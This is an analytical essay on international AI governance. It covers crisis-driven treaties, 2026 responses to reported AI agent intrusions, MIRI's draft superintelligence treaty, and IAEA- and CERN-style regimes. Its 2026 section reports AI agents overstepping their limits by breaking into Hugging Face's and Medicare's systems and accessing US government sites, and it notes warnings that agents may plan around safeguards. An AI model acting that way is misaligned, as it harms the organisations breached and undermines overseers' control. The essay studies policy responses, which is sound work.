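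The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such an accident a focusing event, which he defined in the 1990s as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at about the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to play it down first.

Birkland found that reform also depends on who is ready to use the event. American seismologists and engineers had long pressed for safer buildings, so Congress listened to them after an earthquake. No comparable group of experts campaigned to prevent hurricane damage, and debate after a hurricane was mostly about relief.

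Chatham House argued in a March 2026 paper that an AI crisis could make global rules possible, because governments would suddenly have more to lose by not acting, and those that normally block agreements would find it harder to do so. Any lasting result depends on four conditions: people must see the event as a shared problem, someone must have accepted authority to respond, institutions must already exist to carry out decisions, and the main powers must want roughly the same thing.

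The banking crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions fairly well. It hit every major economy, economists understood how it spread, and central banks were already in place to respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and made banks hold more capital. WannaCry, a malicious program that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017, prompted a smaller response. It disrupted British hospitals and cost the health service £92 million, but governments mainly strengthened their own cyber agencies.

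Chatham House wants governments to have draft treaties and emergency procedures ready for a crisis, because the opportunity to act ends when attention moves on, and rules improvised in a hurry may be bad.

### Three crises and the agreements that followed

Three older crises give some idea of how long international agreements take.

| Crisis | Agreement | Months after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, ended 28 October 1962 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow, 20 June 1963 | 8 |
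| Cuban missile crisis | Ban on nuclear tests except underground, 5 August 1963 | 9 |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping after them, 26 September 1986 | 5 |
| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | 98 |
| COVID-19, an international emergency from 30 January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 20 May 2025 | 64 |
| COVID-19 | Annex to the Pandemic Agreement | Unfinished after 82 |

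The Cuban missile crisis was visible to everyone once American diplomats showed the United Nations photographs of the missiles, and nobody doubted whose they were. Very few people died. Both leaders had been badly frightened, and both were still in office the following summer. A hotline was easy to agree on because some of their messages during the crisis had taken many hours to arrive.

The test ban was harder to negotiate. Negotiators had been working on one since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. After the crisis, the two sides quickly agreed to ban only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance without inspectors. They went on testing underground for decades.

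The Soviet government tried to keep Chernobyl quiet. It announced the accident on the third day, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station and the wind direction had indicated its source. About 30 people died within months, and scientists expect thousands of later deaths from cancer, but other countries were still able to respond. Two conventions adopted in 1986 require governments to report accidents that could spread radiation abroad and set out how to ask for help. They contain no penalties and didn't make any reactor safer. The treaty on reactor safety took eight years, and it relies on governments reviewing each other's reports.

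Five months was enough partly because the negotiators could work from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. This fits Chatham House's observation that crises mostly lead to the use of existing mechanisms and seldom to the creation of new ones.

COVID-19 was the most visible of the three crises and by far the deadliest. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. It was harder to attribute, because governments still dispute how the virus first infected people. Its first agreement also took by far the longest to reach. Governments can't sign the Pandemic Agreement until they settle its unfinished annex, under which countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and participating drug companies would offer part of their vaccines and medicines in return.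 Rich countries with drug companies and poorer countries that might supply the samples disagree about the terms. The United States has left the organisation.

More deaths evidently don't bring a faster treaty. The quick agreements required little of governments, such as a telephone line or a promise to report accidents, while the slow ones would have meant somebody losing money or control. Three crises are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches what one would expect from Downs and colleagues' work on the depth of treaties.

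Precedents like these also make crises look safer than they are, because they come only from crises that people survived. Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviet Union would have gone to war over the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even". If he was even roughly right, the hotline that followed was far too small a benefit to justify the risk.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

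In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored security concerns staff raised months earlier. The warnings made little difference until after the breach, much as Chatham House would expect.

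The main public responses came within about five months.

| Response | Who signed | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's brief, 21 September | Nobody; the panel's 40 experts issued it | Nothing | Nobody |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing; it urges testing, incident reports and work towards an international institution | Nobody |
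| Security Council briefing, 23 September | Nobody; three company heads spoke | Nothing | Nobody |
| White House commitment, 29 September | President Trump and six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board | The companies themselves |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies, on the Dutch government's list | Disclosure of risks, ways to shut models down, and sharing of information about incidents | National authorities, where they have set standards |
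| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system rather than a laboratory: an AI had a goal its developers did not intend, it was able to pursue that goal, and its environment let it do so. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, which may learn to plan around safeguards. The panel took two months, which is very fast for an international scientific body.

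The leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian call on the same day used cautious language. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) says companies should accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and UN members should "explore creating" an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain and France were not on the original list. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted one more country the next day.

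Most of these leaders govern countries without a leading AI developer, so they can't stop a training run. But they could pass laws requiring testing before a company sells its models there. Anthony Aguirre, head of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, asked governments to do roughly this. His *Statement* (2026) calls for licences, liability for companies and executives, and exclusion from the market for any company that fails to meet basic safety requirements.

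Both the breach and warnings from inside the industry prompted the call. A few days earlier, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that the warnings worried the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Støre said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. It is therefore hard to know how much the leaders would have done after the breach alone.

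The Security Council is the only body on the list that can bind every state. On 23 September it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who all wanted international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and the day before the meeting President Trump rejected any international scheme to control AI.

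A week later Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line that leaves open later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." For now the auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's own directors. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives them.

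Trump called the accord "morally binding". When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers about their practices. It would therefore be an obvious agency to hold the signatories to their promises.

The Paris declaration goes further, committing its signatories to common methods for evaluating models and safe ways for whistleblowers to raise concerns. Developers also promised to be able to shut down their models during training and internal use, when outsiders usually can't see them. This promise is valuable because a dangerous model might escape long before its release.

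Many of the other promises are qualified, however. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. They will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country that has none. The governments and companies will also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

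Even the published versions of the declaration differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which are missing from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian version lists ten companies, one more than the Dutch version. Only the Dutch version includes verification among the urgent priorities. The declaration is open to new signatures, so the lists may differ because they were compiled hours apart, but governments seldom allow such differences in the wording of a treaty.

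Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign in Paris, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussion. Several of the most important companies are therefore missing from the Paris text, which places more demands on companies than the text they did sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

Britain hopes to bring in the missing governments. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that London wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a Manchester Compact on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has an advantage over Paris because both the United States and China are members. But it works by consensus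 and its declarations aren't legally binding, so Britain may have to accept a weak text or get none.

### How long Australia waited

Several of these texts call for faster incident reporting, and the Australian case shows why. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government through a public mailbox on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month.

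The Australian government therefore spent between 10 and 14 weeks unaware that an AI agent had broken into one of its systems. For most of that time, OpenAI didn't know either. After OpenAI found out, it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Under European data protection law, by comparison, a company normally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator. Görgen adds that OpenAI then left the case off a list of incidents it published with its own rules for reporting them.

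The direct effects were minor, according to Albanese, so the delay did little damage this time. But an agent that was copying itself or preparing a larger attack could do a great deal of damage in 14 weeks. The delay also matters for the theory of focusing events, which assumes that the public and the government find out together. Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl, but an AI intrusion may leave nothing that a neighbouring country can measure. OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and OpenAI didn't notice. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions.

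A company that finds such an incident first can choose when to announce it and how to describe it. Repeated disclosures may also have less effect. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. This openness is welcome, but the public may come to see further cases as routine, just as it pays little attention to most data breaches.

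### A fast start or words in place of rules

The first statements of 2026 came sooner than any of the earlier agreements, but binding commitments have taken longer than they did after Chernobyl, when governments adopted two conventions in about five months. In early December, about five months after the Hugging Face breach, governments had signed no treaty on AI incidents and published no draft of one. They could still match the pace of 1963 if they signed a binding agreement by about April 2027.

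After a dangerous AI incident, states seem most likely to agree quickly on a convention for reporting such incidents. It would require little of them, like the agreements that quickly followed the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, and both the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris declaration already support better reporting. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September could be a start between those two countries. Limits on how capable AI may become would require states to give up far more. The test ban is the only precedent for rivals agreeing quickly to restrict their own weapons development, and it still allowed them to test underground.

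Voluntary texts can be useful preparation for treaties. The nuclear guidelines of 1984 and 1985 were not binding, but they made it possible to draft two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident. If a worse AI incident happens, negotiators will be able to take the promise of shutdown mechanisms from Paris and the requirement for outside auditors from Washington, and make them compulsory.

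Voluntary agreements may reduce the pressure to pass a law. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made a House task force's proposals obsolete, less than two years after their publication. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would start by early 2027 and help decide how companies report incidents. A government that later wanted stricter rules would have to replace a system the companies had already designed for themselves.

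Most of the rules that can now be enforced predate the Hugging Face breach. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents, and a 2025 California law requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days. Neither law covers every intrusion by an AI agent. Duball reports that a legal group has also sued OpenAI over the breach under California's computer hacking law, arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defence. The lawsuit supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that existing law can adapt. If the group wins, companies will have a financial reason to supervise their agents, though the courts may take years to decide.

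The response so far in 2026 has quickly produced statements that have some value as drafts, but very little progress on rules. AI will keep advancing while rules are written. Nuclear reactors were no more powerful in September 1986, when the Chernobyl conventions were adopted, than in April, when the accident happened. If AI kept improving at its recent pace, the length of task it can handle would grow by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.4 in the five months that the Chernobyl conventions took, and more than 500-fold in the 64 months before the Pandemic Agreement.

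Suppose that one serious AI incident happens every month, and that each has a 1% chance of being a disaster that people can't recover from. Both numbers are invented. The chance of at least one such disaster is about 5% over five months, 47% over 64 months and 63% over the 98 months it took to agree on reactor safety. More capable AI would presumably raise the 1%. Waiting for an incident to force an agreement is therefore a tolerable plan for agreements that take five months, such as a duty to report, but a very poor one for limits on the technology itself, which past crises suggest could take years.

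## What a governance regime would need where institutions are missing

In the 1870s James Ritty, who owned a saloon in Dayton, Ohio, suspected his bartenders of pocketing customers' money. He and his brother invented a machine that displayed and counted every sale, and they patented it in 1879. It became the cash register. The machine reduced how much Ritty had to trust his bartenders, but it worked only if they used it and he could dismiss anyone who didn't.

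A governance regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures that govern a field. Governments that want one for AI before a disaster forces it on them will have to start with the institutions they have now. Where they can't rely on an institution, they may be able to use a device like Ritty's instead, but such a device usually depends on some other institution, which may also be missing.

### Substitutes for the four functions

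Rivals that don't trust each other can use inspections, together with a penalty that costs a cheat more than it hoped to gain. Suppose cheating brings a gain G if nobody detects it in time and a penalty F if somebody does, and that the chance of detection is p. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

F ≥ G × (1 − p)/p

Better inspection reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from cheating. If they have a 10% chance, it must be at least nine times as large. Someone must also be able to collect the penalty, so governments could deposit money or chips with a neutral country beforehand. But no deposit is likely to deter a government that expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world.

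Lasting commitment is harder to replace, because governments change their minds. An automatic trigger helps by making a rule take effect unless people agree to stop it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had one. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, but under the agreement, if a participant reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany reported a breach in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite Russian and Chinese objections.

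Automatic triggers are weaker when a government sets them for itself. In 2011 the US Congress passed automatic spending cuts that would begin if it failed to agree on reducing the deficit. The cuts began in March 2013, and Congress softened them that December. Penalties for leaving an international regime and benefits for members, such as a reliable supply of chips, can give later governments a reason to stay. These incentives have much less effect on a country that makes its own chips.

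To limit power, a regime can divide control of important systems, rotate the people in charge, give each body a narrow mandate and set expiry dates. Switzerland's presidency, for example, rotates every year among the seven members of its government. In a technical agency, though, frequent changes at the top may leave permanent staff in control. Expiry dates don't guarantee that powers will end. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress granted new surveillance powers and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but it made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

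A regime can make up for slow collective reasoning by settling beforehand what will count as a danger and who will act. American law has done this for banks since 1991. Regulators must take increasingly severe measures as a bank's capital falls below fixed levels, and normally have 90 days to take over or close a bank that falls to the lowest level. But Silicon Valley Bank met the highest capital standard in March 2023, when its depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Regulators closed it the next day. The thresholds measured capital, while the immediate danger was that depositors would panic. A limit on computing power could similarly miss an AI model made dangerous by a better training method.

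| What the regime cannot rely on | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between rivals | Inspections, and penalties larger than a cheat's gain | Nobody may be able to impose the penalty on a great power |
| Long resolve | Automatic triggers | Governments can switch off triggers they set for themselves |
| Long resolve | Costly exit and benefits for members | A self-sufficient country loses little by leaving |
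| Limits on power | Divided keys and rotation | Keyholders may collude or block necessary action, and permanent staff may gain control |
| Limits on power | Narrow mandates and expiry dates | Frightened legislators widen mandates and renew powers |
| Timely collective reasoning | Thresholds and authority agreed in advance | The threshold may measure the wrong thing or become outdated |

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

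MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses most of these substitutes. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which California's law classes a model as "frontier". Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. A technical body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

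| What the draft requires | What it stands in for | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Members move all but small groups of chips into declared facilities within 120 days | Trust | Police and courts that really look for their own country's hidden chips |
| Members normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members | Long resolve | Cooperation from Taiwan, which makes most AI chips but probably couldn't sign |
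| The technical body's head can tighten limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days without the Council's approval | Timely reasoning, with a limit on power | Agreement between the United States and China within 30 days |
| The Council can order a surprise inspection, with access within 24 hours | Trust | Consent from both Council members |
| Members may sabotage or attack a prohibited project as a last resort | A court and a police force | Restraint between nuclear powers |
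| A country that leaves gives 12 months' notice and surrenders or disables its chips | Long resolve | Somebody able to take the chips away |

The inspection clause would be least useful in the United States and China, where it matters most, because the Council can order an inspection only by consensus and either country could block one on its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. MIRI's draft partly makes up for this by having each power gather its own intelligence and by stationing inspectors permanently in declared data centres. A surprise inspection that allows 24 hours for access would come too late, since the draft's figures imply that 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about three hours.

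The Council also needs consensus to rule that somebody has broken the agreement. If American spies found a secret Chinese data centre, the Council couldn't condemn it without China's vote. The United States would then have to tolerate the data centre or take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. Members promise not to treat proper Protective Actions as aggression, but the two powers would have to agree on whether an action was proper. The draft therefore assumes a court that both great powers would obey. Without one, enforcement would depend on much the same threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

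The exit clause has a similar problem. MIRI's researchers admit that exit would be hard to prevent in practice, since sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nobody could force the United States to give up its chips. The draft mentions stronger options, such as switches that let each power disable the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew a licence. These are better than a promise to surrender chips after a quarrel, because they would be in place before it began. But each power would have to give its main rival the ability to shut down part of its economy.

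The 30-day rule sensibly limits the technical body's power, but it also makes looser limits the default. Suppose the ban on research failed and the computing power needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the rate the draft cites. After five years without an agreement on lower limits, a legal training run could produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train today, 243 times the legal limit. An automatic trigger could reverse the default by cutting the limit to a third of its previous level each year unless both powers agreed to keep it higher.

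### An inspection agency

The most common model for governing AI internationally is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the nuclear regime among the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections. The leaders behind the Finnish-Norwegian call want UN members to explore creating an institution with some of the IAEA's functions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal to create an international AI agency by 2028, starting with negotiations between the United States and China.

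The IAEA keeps accounts of the nuclear material that governments declare, and checks the declarations with seals, cameras and routine visits. It can also ask for a special inspection if its information is insufficient. Inspectors report to a Board of Governors, which can refer a violation to the Security Council. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that countries accept these arrangements in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

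An AI agency would have trouble copying the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium, because AI ability can't be weighed and counting chips is only a rough substitute. The bargain of accepting inspections in return for access to technology would also be weaker. A country that imports chips might accept inspectors in order to keep buying them, but the United States doesn't need anybody's permission to use its own chips.

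The agency would also need access, and the IAEA cannot force states to admit its inspectors. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and an interim peace accord in June 2026 raised hopes that inspections would resume. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, believed the accord gave inspectors access. But Iran had indicated that key sites would stay closed until it had a final deal and sanctions relief.

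In October Grossi appealed to the Security Council for immediate access, which he called "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By mid-November, inspectors still hadn't seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran replied that talks on monitoring couldn't go ahead while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). By then, inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for 17 months.

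MIRI's draft cites the June 2025 bombing of Iran as a precedent for Protective Actions. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran has not told the IAEA how much of its enriched uranium survived or where it is. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% before the attacks. Using force against a violator can therefore leave inspectors without the access they need to check whether it worked. The problem would be worse with AI, because somebody could carry a copy of a model out of a data centre before an attack.

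Iran is an extreme case, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities around the world. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers the charge that the IAEA has failed by noting that it has been remarkably successful, including at monitoring, according to most assessments. The IAEA gave a clear alarm about Iran by reporting that it couldn't get in. An AI agency could also report that it had been denied access without needing an army. But it could get inspectors into a great power's secret data centre only if that power had no veto in the Security Council.

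*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a further objection, that the bombing of Hiroshima left governments in broad agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, whereas they disagree about the danger of AI. An agency might help them agree by giving them better evidence, but someone would have to create the agency first.

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the model for a different kind of regime. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several works on a "CERN for AI", in which countries would do advanced research together. If the leading countries shared their best AI, they would have less reason to race each other.

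Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding treaty forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

CERN is good at keeping to long plans. The US Congress cancelled a large particle collider in 1993, after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and started it up in 2008. A treaty obliged each member to pay its share, so no single parliament could easily end the project in a bad budget year.

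CERN's members have no incentive to cheat, however, because no government gains power over another by discovering a particle first. CERN can therefore publish everything, and its members can run their own laboratories too. A joint AI laboratory couldn't publish its most dangerous models. And if the United States and China joined it while continuing their own projects, it would just add another competitor to the race. To avoid that, each would have to limit its own projects and check that the other had done the same, which is the problem the laboratory was supposed to solve.

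A joint laboratory would also be hard to fund. CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, about 0.3% of what the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. The laboratory would need most of the leading companies' chips and researchers, so governments would have to pay for them, commandeer them or persuade the companies to join.

A quarrel between member countries would also do more harm at a joint AI laboratory than at CERN. When CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine, both sides lost some colleagues. A country expelled from an AI laboratory would keep its researchers' knowledge and have a good reason to start racing the others. If the host country sent soldiers to seize the building, it might get the world's most powerful AI. Dividing the model's keys among several keyholders could make it useless to the soldiers, provided they couldn't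 coerce enough of the keyholders.

A laboratory limited to allies would be easier to set up because it would require less trust. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments, but this would leave the race with China in place. MIRI's draft suggests a more plausible order, in which the halt comes first and a monitored global project is one of the possible conditions for eventually lifting it. Inspectors would already be enforcing limits on everyone outside the project when it began.

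### How long there is to act

All three designs would have to work quickly. Suppose a company releases a closed model much better than earlier ones at breaking into computers. The interval before an open-weight model catches up gives defenders time to prepare, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute.

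Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. The 64-day figure is more useful for a governance regime because it is how long people had to wait to download a model as good as the closed one. Using a different index, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

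Open-weight models seem to be further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, put the cyber gap at six to seven months. AISI found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be further behind overall, with the cyber abilities of a closed model from February 2026 and the overall abilities of one from December 2025.

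The times below are assumptions. The middle column describes a regime whose members have already agreed on tests, thresholds and who decides. In the right-hand column, governments have to agree on these after the model appears.

| Step | Days with authority agreed in advance | Days if governments improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a dangerous ability | 14 | 30 |
| Assess it | 21 | 30 |
| Convene the decision-makers | 3 | 45 |
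| Decide what to do | 7 | 60 |
| Put the decision into effect | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 75 | 225 |

The assumptions are plausible. AISI had tested GLM-5.2 by the month after its release. The 45 days assumed for convening fall within the four to eight weeks that Bessent expected before the American and Chinese talks. Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. But sixty days for an improvised decision is optimistic, since the Chernobyl conventions took five months.

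The prepared regime needs 75 days, so it would finish well within the cybersecurity windows. It would also meet the 93-day figure but miss the 64-day one. The improvised response, at 225 days, would miss all of them, including the seven-month window. Raschka gives the lag at release for five open-weight models since 2024: 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days. The prepared regime would have been in time for three of them and the improvised response for none.

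Preparation saves 150 days in this example, 95 of them from convening and deciding faster. Better tests would save much less time than a prior agreement on who may act. But slow detection could undo the gain. A delay of 10 to 14 weeks, as in the Medicare case, would use up the whole 64-day window before anyone began to assess the problem.

Earlier access would also help. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach these scores with private models before releasing anything. If inspectors could test a model 60 days before its release, a 64-day window would become 124 days, which is long enough for the prepared regime but still too short for the improvised one.

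A regime could put a decision into effect by persuading a developer to keep its weights private for longer. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, delayed releasing the weights of that model's successor to finish safety work. The time defenders have before an open-weight model arrives therefore depends partly on what a few companies choose to do. If the developer won't wait, defenders have to repair their software before the model is released, and the repairs can themselves help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

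### Requirements that conflict

A regime that could act within 75 days might also act wrongly in that time. Dividing the keys guards against this, but it can also prevent necessary action. Suppose each keyholder decides independently, with a 10% chance of wrongly refusing when action is needed and a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse.

| Keys needed | Chance that a necessary action fails | Chance that an abuse succeeds |
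|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 7 of 7 | 52% | 0.00001% |

MIRI's council needs two keys out of two. Requiring five out of seven would be safer, because the council could tolerate two mistaken refusals and an abuse would still need five participants. The benefit would be smaller in practice, since allied governments tend to vote together rather than decide independently. The main obstacle, though, is that neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a rule that lets five other countries overrule it.

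The regime could also let a few keyholders impose a short pause but require many to lift a limit. This makes sense because an unnecessary 30-day pause costs money, while nobody can undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model. An inspector's emergency powers should have an expiry date, which makes the regime less dangerous, but the limits on AI should not, because if they lapse, the regime ends as New START did.

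Inspection conflicts with secrecy. Under MIRI's draft, anybody training a model above 10^22 operations would have to show the technical body all the training code and data, and the body couldn't keep anything it learned secret from the United States or China. American companies would in effect be showing their methods to the Chinese government, and Chinese companies would be showing theirs to the American government. The low limit on training makes this less damaging, because nobody could legally use the secrets to train a much stronger model. But the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, where a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it. Sealed AI inspectors might eventually make up for some of the missing access, if both sides came to trust them.

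A regime strong enough to stop a determined state could also become oppressive. The draft would have governments track chips, interview researchers and watch where they work. MIRI's researchers reply that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence would leave control of it to perhaps one to ten people. That is a good reply if superintelligence would obey its makers, but MIRI's researchers expect that it probably wouldn't, in which case its makers would have no power to abuse. For readers who share that expectation, preventing extinction alone has to justify the surveillance.

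### Whether flawed institutions can build a sound regime

Institutions that are too weak to govern AI may also be too weak to create a regime that could. The same governments that neglect cheap improvements would have to write, fund and staff any of these regimes. A halt to AI would depend on much of the coordination that its supporters find missing, and an inspection agency or joint laboratory would depend on some of it.

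Flawed governments founded every international body that works, so this argument cannot be right if taken literally. The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol have since struggled for decades over climate change. Their weaknesses mattered less for the Protocol because its task was narrow and its benefits were large.

Supporters of an AI agency therefore suggest starting with narrow tasks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the IAEA's safeguards are now extensive but at first applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency could grow in the same way. MIRI's draft also outlines a possible staged path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on essential services. They would then add secure communication channels, yearly confidential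 reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. They would test inspections and negotiate limits only after that.

The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 would fit the second of these stages. They have not announced any exchange of data about their data centres or advance notice of training runs.

The nuclear example also shows how slowly an institution's narrow mandate can widen. The IAEA was 40 years old when it adopted a model agreement for more intrusive inspections in 1997, after missing Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and countries can still decline to sign such an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectors. MIRI's draft sets no dates for its stages. If the three stages before the full agreement took two years each, and the computing power needed for a given AI ability kept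 falling threefold a year, the power needed would fall more than 700-fold before the limits applied.

Governments would do best to begin with narrow tasks that a stronger regime would need anyway. A register of new AI chips, for example, would reveal few secrets, require little trust and be necessary for almost any limit on training. A telephone hotline is useful in a crisis, but it would not help inspectors do their work. Governments could also agree at the start on conditions that would trigger later steps automatically. If two yearly audits found the register accurate, advance notice of large training runs would become compulsory unless both powers voted against it.
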